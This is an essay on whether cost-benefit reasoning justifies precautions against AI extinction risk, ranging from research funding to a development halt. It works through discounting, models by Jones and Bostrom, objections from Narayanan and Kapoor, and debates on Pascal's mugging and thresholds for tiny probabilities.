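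Governments also give less weight to benefits that come later. American agencies use annual discount rates of 2 to 7 percent, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At 7 percent, a benefit of $4.8 trillion ten years from now is worth $2.5 trillion today. If it comes in a hundred years, it is worth $5.6 billion at 7 percent and $666 billion at 2 percent. The general version of the survey question gives no date, so its median alone isn't enough to estimate how much a measure is worth.

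*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a further problem with discounting. People who think humanity may not survive have less reason to invest in the future, so a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. The paper uses this to explain why societies spend too little on preventing such dangers, and calls for institutions that take a longer view.

The example also leaves out people in other countries, future generations, and futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses power. Including them would raise the value of the measure, though nobody knows how to estimate how much the last would add.

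### What present citizens would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which include 10 percent for AI, they put the combined risk over the next century at 17 percent or more. That is about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is the same in each decade. By these estimates, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

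Their case for spending more goes as follows:

1. A ten-year package of measures would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. AI safety and governance research would get at most $10 billion.
2. The package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
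3. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range in 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting the benefit at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. It passes the cost-benefit test even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, it returns more than $20 for every dollar spent.

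The second step is the weak one. They support it by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is plausible, but it is a judgement and gives no separate figure for AI. On their conservative valuation, the $10 billion for AI research would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1 percent per decade, so the research would have to remove only about 0.15 percent of that risk. If the risk were 0.01 percent per decade, it would have to remove about 15 percent, which is much harder to believe.

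Shulman and Thornley exclude future generations for a political reason. A government that treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming moral catastrophe could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for permanently isolated colonies. Voters would reject this, but they have no such reason to reject spending that matches what they would pay for their own safety. Countries could also share the cost, so a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points could be worthwhile for a group of countries even though it would fail the conservative test for the United States alone.

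### How much spending does a 1 percent risk justify?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity during it. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

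In his model, society chooses what share of its income, *s*, to spend on reducing a single risk that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. The best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With η = 0.01, δ = 1 percent and *V* = 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

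In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He finds that a society facing a 1 percent risk should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. At a starting risk of 0.5 percent it should spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and at 0.1 percent it should spend nothing. He also ran 10 million simulations, varying the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent along with other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

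These figures, from a March 2025 draft, look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If all ten years are counted as a cost, his baseline assumptions justify spending only when the starting risk is above about 2.4 percent.

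That doesn't make safety spending a bad investment, because Jones also assumes that money is not very effective at reducing the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package removes more than ten times as much of the risk per dollar. People who agree on the probability of disaster and the value of a life can still disagree about whether to spend anything. Nobody has good data on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number.

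### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), examines the opposite problem, how much risk people should accept to get the benefits of AI. He considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how much people who are already rich value extra consumption.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 4.5 times what a person consumes in it, as Jones's later figures imply, and AI would raise consumption tenfold. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, life becomes about 51 percent better, which would justify up to a 34 percent risk of death. If the value of extra consumption instead falls as fast as in Jones's later model, life becomes only 20 percent better, which would justify a risk of up to 17 percent, and even unlimited consumption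 would raise that limit only to 18 percent.

Jones finds that people may accept relatively large risks if AI also lengthens lives. The highest risks they would accept are well above the survey's 5 percent, so someone who expects such benefits could consistently believe the survey's estimate and still want to build AI. But the simplified calculation assumes that people who refuse AI never become richer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to allow for growth without AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. The possible gain is also much smaller if the alternative to building AI now is building it a few years later.

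### The lives that delay would cost

A common criticism of arguments about catastrophe is that they count the danger of an activity but not its benefits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls this criticism "partially fair". The criticism doesn't apply when a safety standard comes from trade-offs that people already accept, because those trade-offs account for benefits. But trade-offs made for power stations don't reflect the benefits people might expect from superintelligence.

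The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of AI to a wide audience, has made the most detailed case that caution could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

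He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live about 1,400 more. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These are the points at which average life expectancy is the same either way. They are not risks that Bostrom says society should accept.

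He then asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. These are some of the best delays in the simplest version of the timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
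| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

At a starting risk of 5 percent, a year of research that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by 0.5 percentage points. In the model, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying of other causes during that year, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. When the starting risk is higher, each year of research lowers it by more percentage points, so a longer delay is worthwhile.

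Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the next few years. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, although most people alive are not old. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves every year, using that lower rate in his model makes the best delay about 2.4 years instead of seven months. If the risk falls by only 10 percent a year, the best delay is still zero.

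Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they deploy it widely. In one of his scenarios, where the starting risk is 5 percent, the pause lasts 3.6 months. People who are old, ill or poor would generally gain from an earlier launch, while the young and comfortable would lose less by waiting.

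The model gives no weight to people who might live later. It also assumes that if a launch doesn't kill everyone, people will live enormously longer, which is far from certain. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expected people to cite it as support for acceleration even though it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. A reply, evidently from Bostrom, said that he wouldn't endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint all things considered, but thought it worth working out as part of a fuller view. The paper says that it doesn't support any particular policy.

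### Can a state restrict people because of a disputed belief?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a state is not entitled to restrict freedom because of disputed beliefs, and this objection would stand even if the cost-benefit case for precaution looked good. A developer who can't release a model openly is definitely worse off, and no one can tell from a survey median why that particular model is dangerous.

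The best reply is that leaving developers alone also relies on a disputed belief, that what they are building is safe enough. Reasonable people can reject that belief too, and they would die along with everyone else if it were wrong. Even governments that take liberty seriously may stop people from endangering others without their consent. They don't always wait for agreement on the odds, as the United States showed when it paused funding for dangerous virus research.

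The objection still counts against measures that impose heavy and uneven burdens. Withholding public money from an experiment interferes less than forbidding a company to do research with its own money. A legislature that wants to go further can reduce the problem by debating the measure openly, giving it an expiry date and letting those affected challenge it. Disclosure rules hardly restrict anyone, and they would produce some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to have.

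### When a restriction makes things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. In their longer work on AI policy, they argue that confining powerful models to a few approved developers creates single points of failure and leaves society less able to defend itself. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Development could move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
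- An exemption for national security could move work from civilian laboratories to the military.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden and more dangerous.
- A pause that comes too early could seem pointless, making people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- The machinery needed to enforce a pause could make governments more authoritarian.

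A cost-benefit calculation can include the chance that a restriction backfires. Suppose a restriction cuts the risk by 20 percent if it works and raises it by 20 percent if it backfires. With a 30 percent chance of backfiring, it lowers the risk by 8 percent on average instead of 20 percent. If it is more likely to backfire than to work, it raises the risk on average, on top of whatever it costs.

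Defenders of restrictions can reply that many of these failures depend on how the restrictions are designed. An international agreement that covers military work and includes inspections would avoid some of them, although Bostrom warns that it could be harder to end and could give its enforcers dangerous power. The claim that restrictions raise the risk is as untested as the survey's estimate, so it is a good reason to examine each proposal separately but can't justify confident opposition to all of them.

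### Sunstein's objection and the maximin rule

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because action and inaction both carry risks and the principle forbids both. He says people think it gives them guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. With AI, someone worried about the technology may forget the diseases it could cure, while a patient waiting for a cure may overlook its dangers.

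*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) tries to avoid this problem by limiting the strong principle to ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery. The paper treats ruin as infinitely bad because it is permanent, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. This invites the charge of Pascalian reasoning. Banning advanced AI also carries some chance of ruin, for example from an engineered pandemic that AI could have helped humanity survive. The expected loss is then infinite with or without a ban, so the calculation can't show which is worse.

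A better reply is to apply the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, so it is most attractive to people who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can estimate the risk. If the worst result of developing superintelligence is extinction and the worst result of waiting is a poorer and sicker century, waiting is the maximin choice.

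The maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would be absurd in everyday life. People who followed it would never cross a road, because they might be killed. The philosopher John Rawls therefore thought the rule reasonable only under certain conditions, which Stephen Gardiner later used to defend a limited precautionary principle. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure by following the rule, and have alternatives that could turn out unacceptably. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic possibilities.

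AI arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It is much less clear that people care little about the possible gains. A healthy person in a rich country might be content to wait, but a dying patient would lose everything by waiting. Waiting may also not be secure if it leaves humanity exposed to other disasters, or if another country keeps developing AI. Maximin therefore supports a short, well-designed delay more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

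Sunstein supports special measures against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments consider the dangers of both acting and not acting and look for cheap ways to reduce them. His criticism therefore does not rule out precautions against AI, but their supporters have to show what the precautions would cost.

### What the researchers want

In the 2024 ESPAI wave, 34 percent of the AI researchers surveyed wanted AI to advance faster, 34 percent wanted it to advance more slowly, and 29 percent preferred the current pace. A much larger share, 72 percent, wanted more safety research.

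In the same wave, 51 percent of those who answered the direct questions gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. If the groups who answered the two sets of questions were similar, at least a third of these more worried researchers did not want slower progress. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, doubt that slowing down would help, or be reluctant to slow their own work. Quoting their risk estimates as support for a pause therefore misrepresents many of them. Their support for safety research is easier to use as evidence for policy, because it concerns a specific kind of measure and they have some expertise in what research can achieve.

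### Which precautions pass the test?

The table below applies the worked example to the five rungs of precaution. Each credence is the chance that AI kills everyone in the United States at the end of the next ten years. Each measure runs for those ten years, and its full cost is paid at the start. A discount rate of 7 percent roughly halves the value of the lives saved. The last four columns show the benefit per dollar spent, compared with doing nothing, so a measure passes if the number is above 1.

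The $10 billion for research is Shulman and Thornley's upper figure. The other costs and all the risk reductions are illustrative guesses. Licensing costs 0.1 percent of GDP a year, to cover testing and delayed products. Limits cost 1 percent and a halt 5 percent, because they give up more of what AI could add to the economy. The halt removes only half the risk because some developers might continue in secret and others would resume later.

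| Precaution | Cost over ten years | Share of risk removed | 5% credence | 1% credence | 0.1% credence | 0.01% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | $10 billion | 1% | 123 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Disclosure and audits | $30 billion | 2% | 82 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Licensing with safety tests | $289 billion | 10% | 42 | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Limits on the most capable systems | $2.9 trillion | 20% | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
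| A halt | $14.5 trillion | 50% | 4.2 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

 

On these assumptions, every measure is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is 5 percent, but none is if the probability is 0.01 percent. At the lower probability, a research programme would be worth funding if it cost less than $2.5 billion and still removed 1 percent of the risk.

A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than a less expensive one. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, limits return $1.70 for each dollar spent. But they cost $2.6 trillion more than licensing and add only about $2.5 trillion in benefits, so licensing alone is slightly better. At 5 percent, the extra cost of limits is clearly worth paying, and so is the extra cost of a halt.

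Which column applies also depends on when the danger comes. The hundred-year version of the survey question had a median answer of 5 percent, which is about 0.5 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, licensing returns about $4.30 for each dollar, limits about 90 cents and a halt about 40 cents. Someone who expects most of the danger within ten years should use the 5 percent column instead.

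Bostrom's concern could mean that a halt loses more lives than it saves. About 3 million Americans die each year, or 30 million in a decade. If superintelligence would have saved a tenth of them, a ten-year halt would lose 3 million lives. By halving the extinction risk, the halt would save 1.7 million expected lives if that risk is estimated at 1 percent, and 8.5 million if it is estimated at 5 percent.

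## Whether the argument relies on tiny probabilities and huge stakes

In a cost-benefit calculation, a large enough possible loss can justify precaution even when its probability is tiny. Some critics think the case for precaution against AI works only in this way, which they call Pascalian reasoning.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician of the seventeenth century, argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that God exists. Belief has a finite cost, such as giving up some pleasures. If God exists, believers gain an eternity in heaven, which is infinitely good. With a probability *p* that God exists, the expected value of believing is

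*p* × ∞ − the cost of believing = ∞.

This holds for every *p* above zero, so it makes no difference whether *p* is a half or one in a trillion.

The same arithmetic supports absurd plans. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of a person who will believe in God only if their lottery ticket wins. The chance of winning is one in a billion, but a billionth of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as believing straight away.

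Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gets a similar result without infinity, developing a problem that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had named in a blog post. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, but Pascal replies that he is much less likely to deliver such a large sum. The mugger tries again:

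1. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal.
2. The mugger claims to have magic powers. Pressed for a number, Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. He puts the chance that the mugger would also keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion.
3. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days.
4. Multiplying the promise by its probability gives 100 happy days, for a price of one.

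Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. His defence worked while he thought larger promises were less likely to come true, but it fails in step 2, where he commits to the same probability for promises of any size. An offer with a probability *p* of paying *V* is worth more than its cost *C* whenever *V* is greater than *C*/*p*. If *V* has no upper limit, a large enough *V* makes the offer worth accepting at any probability above zero. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022), continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of expected value.

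### Ignoring small probabilities

Pascal could also refuse the mugger by treating very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and in 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set the limit at 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance of a healthy 56-year-old man dying within the next day, a risk Buffon thought such men ignored.

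The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rational people need not consider outcomes with arbitrarily low probabilities. As Wilkinson (2022) explains in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Smith reasons that people have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so any sensible decision rule must allow a margin of error. If they may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, they may also ignore one whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. Someone who may ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000 could then ignore those below 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and eventually any outcome, however likely.

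A common defence of expected value is that choosing by it works out well over many repeated bets. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not long enough for bets on tiny probabilities to average out. Wilkinson grants that this objection has some force when people are choosing for themselves, but thinks it has less force in moral decisions, because countless people make such decisions and their results can average out across the world.

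### Thresholds depend on how people divide up outcomes

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also lead to different conclusions about the same risk, depending on how its outcomes are divided. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an offer of a 50 percent chance of ten more happy years. If those years count as one outcome, its probability is far above any threshold. But they could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who ignored each of them would conclude that the offer was worthless.

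Suppose that the 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI consists of a thousand equally likely routes to disaster. Each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, half of Buffon's limit. A government that applied the limit to each route would ignore all of them, and so the whole 5 percent.

Dividing the risk into shorter periods has a similar effect. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 712,000 a day, 1 in 23,400 a month and 1 in 1,950 a year. People applying Buffon's limit would therefore ignore the risk if they decided every month, but not if they decided every year.

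Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. All the routes to extinction are then grouped at the bad end, so the rule counts their combined probability of 5 percent. But the rule gives strange results near the threshold. It can rank saving one life above saving 10^80 lives because the larger rescue is very slightly less likely and falls just below the threshold. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either lets tiny probabilities dominate or produces circular preferences.

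### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

His main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. Spending it on malaria bednets would certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Under fanaticism, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

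Wilkinson admits this goes against his own intuition, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results matter even to people who reject fanaticism, because they suggest someone can dismiss a 1 percent risk from AI simply because it feels like zero.

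### Why every answer has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that no theory can avoid these problems entirely. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. The man accepts, and he keeps accepting further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades he has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and he dies that night.

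Every trade looked sensible, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of such choices must be timid, reckless or non-transitive:

- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly riskier gamble, however much larger its prize.
- A reckless theory gives up any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
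- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. Under a theory that is not timid, every gamble has a better alternative with a slightly lower probability of winning. Repeating this step makes the probability as small as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

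Under timid theories, the value of helping people today can depend on how well life went in distant galaxies long ago, because further good adds hardly anything if the universe already contains nearly the maximum value the theory allows. Under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite reward. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) argues that people who followed such a theory would in practice spend their time pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. But according to Tarsney (*Against Anti-Fanaticism*, 2023), rejecting fanaticism altogether conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome can be made better or worse.

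### Five percent is not a tiny probability

People can decide what to do about a 5 percent risk without solving the paradox of Pascal's mugging. Five percent is 500 times Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000. A credence of 1 percent is still 100 times the limit, and 0.1 percent is ten times. Someone can refuse to pay the mugger and still take AI risk seriously, as Bostrom does.

The case for precaution also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. Among people alive today, the expected loss is 415 million lives if the whole 5 percent is the chance that everyone dies. Even the risk to one person is enough to make the case, because each person would then have a 5 percent chance of being killed by AI, or 1 percent if only a fifth of the cases mean death. A patient who wants a good reason before taking a drug with a 1 percent chance of killing her is not reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal.

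### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. They raise two objections, one about the value of future lives and one about unsupported numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that some people treat extinction as unfathomably bad because it would prevent every future life that might exist, including simulated ones. On this view, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction was. They think this idea strongly influences the AI safety community.

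The criticism that the argument relies on tiny probabilities and huge stakes is fair when the argument depends on future lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses such an argument to create a new version of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. The stranger appeals to the vast number of people who might live in the future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects them, without needing to claim magical powers. If the future could hold 10^16 people, a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving it would be worth ten lives in expectation. But the criticism doesn't apply to a version of the argument that counts only people alive today.

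Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the stakes are large even without counting future people. With billions of lives at risk, they write, even a 1 percent probability would mean raising spending by orders of magnitude and considering measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to base such decisions on estimates that no method supports. Their objection would be just as strong if the survey median were 40 percent, because it is about the quality of the evidence, and so about premise 2, rather than about acting on small probabilities.

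Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suggests how poor evidence might still make a bet Pascalian. He compares two offers that each cost pocket change. A shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Both are very unlikely to pay off, but Kaczmarek would accept only the warlord's offer, because snow in Los Angeles would merely surprise him, while a working spell would overturn his understanding of the world. He proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it is possible only on theories they barely believe.

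Extinction by AI would break no known law of nature, but it depends on disputed assumptions, such as that developers will build systems much more capable than people and then lose control of them. Kaczmarek's rule might allow someone who finds these assumptions barely credible to ignore the risk. But that person would be disagreeing with others about AI rather than about how to treat small probabilities. Many researchers evidently find the assumptions credible enough to give the disaster at least a 5 percent chance.

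### Three probabilities that people confuse

Even when the chance of a catastrophe is substantial, the chance of preventing it may be small. The probability that the catastrophe happens is different from the probability that a given policy prevents it, and from the probability that one person's effort makes the difference.

The table gives an example of each for three credences, assuming that a licensing law would remove a tenth of the risk and that one campaigner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the reason the law passes. Both figures are illustrative.

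| Event | Credence 5% | Credence 0.5% | Credence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens without the law | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The law prevents it | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One campaigner makes the difference | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 1 billion |

A government deciding whether to adopt the law needs to know how likely the law is to prevent a catastrophe. With a 5 percent credence in catastrophe, that probability is 1 in 200, which is not tiny. Only the campaigner, deciding how to spend the next year, has to consider a chance of 1 in 20 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that chance amounts to 415 lives saved in expectation.

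If Buffon's limit applies to the probability of an outcome, it doesn't rule out even the campaigner's bet. The probability of extinction is about 5 percent whether or not the campaigner takes part, which is too high to ignore, so any reduction in it counts. Applying the limit to a person's chance of making a difference would rule the bet out, but it would also mean that each of 100,000 campaigners should stay at home, even if together they could get the law passed.

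The survey answers don't directly measure the effect of any policy. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The chance of an impact is close to zero, but that doesn't mean they can skip deflecting it. For AI, the reader doubted that anyone could define a world without precautions, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Some researchers who answered 5 percent may have assumed that governments will act. If so, the risk without government action is higher than 5 percent, and a government that did less because of their answers would be removing the precautions those answers assumed.

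### Seat belts and votes

People act every day on chances that sound Pascalian, such as 1 in 20 million. Shulman and Thornley's comparison with car accidents implies that an American's risk of dying in one is about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 10 million per trip for someone who makes 1,000 trips a year. If a seat belt halves that risk, putting it on saves the wearer's life on about one trip in 20 million.

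One difference is that people wear seat belts repeatedly, while a campaigner may have only one opportunity to influence a particular law. Someone who makes 50,000 trips over 50 years has about a 1 in 400 chance of having their life saved by a belt.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* offers a closer analogy, comparing work on such causes with voting. Voters together decide a national election, so each vote is a small share of a large effect, even though a single vote is extremely unlikely to change the result and nobody votes often enough for this to average out. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* similarly argues that people should treat each choice as part of a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse would then prefer to maximise expected value consistently.

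One way to tell a reasonable long shot from a Pascal's mugging is therefore to ask whether success would be more likely if many people made the same effort. Enough campaigners might get the licensing law passed, which would give a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But if a million people handed over their wallets, Pascal would have no more reason to believe that the mugger had magic powers.

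The campaigner's estimate is still much weaker than the driver's. Crash records show how well seat belts work, and a vote counts for the candidate the voter chose. Nobody has measured a campaigner's influence, and a clumsy campaign could turn legislators against the law. When the expected benefit is as small as 1 in 20 million, a slightly larger chance of doing harm would outweigh it. A person can reasonably doubt that their own work will help and still support the law.

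### Could 5 percent mean almost zero?

This reasoning assumes that the 5 percent reflects what researchers believe. A researcher who considers extinction by AI practically impossible may still write 5 percent because the survey asks for a number and zero seems overconfident. Bostrom's Pascal similarly gives his figure of one in a quadrillion after the mugger reminds him that everyone is fallible and asks exactly how low the probability is. Given the experiment that asked people for a 1-in-X chance, it is reasonable to worry that some survey answers were produced this way. Multiplying those answers by 8.3 billion lives would give a large number that doesn't reflect what the respondents believe.

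Pascal's mugger can increase his promise after he hears Pascal's probability, but the number of people alive who could die in an AI extinction is fixed. So if the true credence is much lower than 5 percent, the expected loss falls in proportion.

If the probability of extinction is 1 in 30 million, the college graduates' median in the 1-in-X format, the expected loss in the United States is about 11 lives. A licensing law that removed a tenth of the risk would save about one expected life, worth around $16 million at the official value, but the law cost $289 billion in the earlier example. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it without any special rule about small probabilities. So if the survey answers really mean a probability near zero, the argument fails because its estimate is wrong, and large stakes can't make up for that unless they include future generations.

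But someone who is only 90 percent sure of this, and otherwise accepts the 5 percent estimate, still puts the probability of extinction at about 0.5 percent, which is 50 times Buffon's limit.

### Where the argument would become Pascalian

Philosophers have not agreed on a threshold. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports that Christian Tarsney has suggested about 1 in a billion for practical purposes, 100,000 times lower than Buffon's limit. He reasons that people are always uncertain how much good the world will contain regardless of what they do, and that this background uncertainty can make it permissible to ignore very unlikely payoffs.

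For AI, a cautious threshold for ignoring a risk is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, applied to the total chance of extinction or disempowerment over a century so that nobody can make the risk look negligible by dividing it into smaller parts. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1 in a million a year, the level below which Britain's Health and Safety Executive usually asks for little further action. The two figures have unrelated origins, so their agreement doesn't prove the threshold is right, but it makes the choice less arbitrary. A credence of a few tenths of a percent is well above the threshold.

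Most of the costly precautions stop being justified before a person's credence gets that low. The earlier worked example counted only Americans alive today and put the whole risk in the next ten years. In that example, a halt stopped being worth its cost at a credence of about 1 in 85, limits on the most capable systems at about 1 in 170, licensing at about 1 in 850 and research at about 1 in 2,500. Counting people in other countries would lower these thresholds, perhaps below Buffon's limit for the cheapest measures.

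If the credence in extinction is below 1 in 10,000, some inexpensive research could still be worthwhile for ordinary reasons. At 1 in 100,000, a programme that removed 1 percent of the risk would save an expected 34 American lives, worth about $480 million at the official value per life. But nobody can reliably tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, so that dollar figure would be little more than a guess.

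Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million and still demanded a halt to AI development would have to count future generations to justify it, which would make the argument Pascalian. They could follow Wilkinson and accept fanaticism, but they would also have to take seriously every other tiny chance of changing the distant future. That includes the chance that a halt stops humanity from building an AI system that would have saved it from some other disaster.
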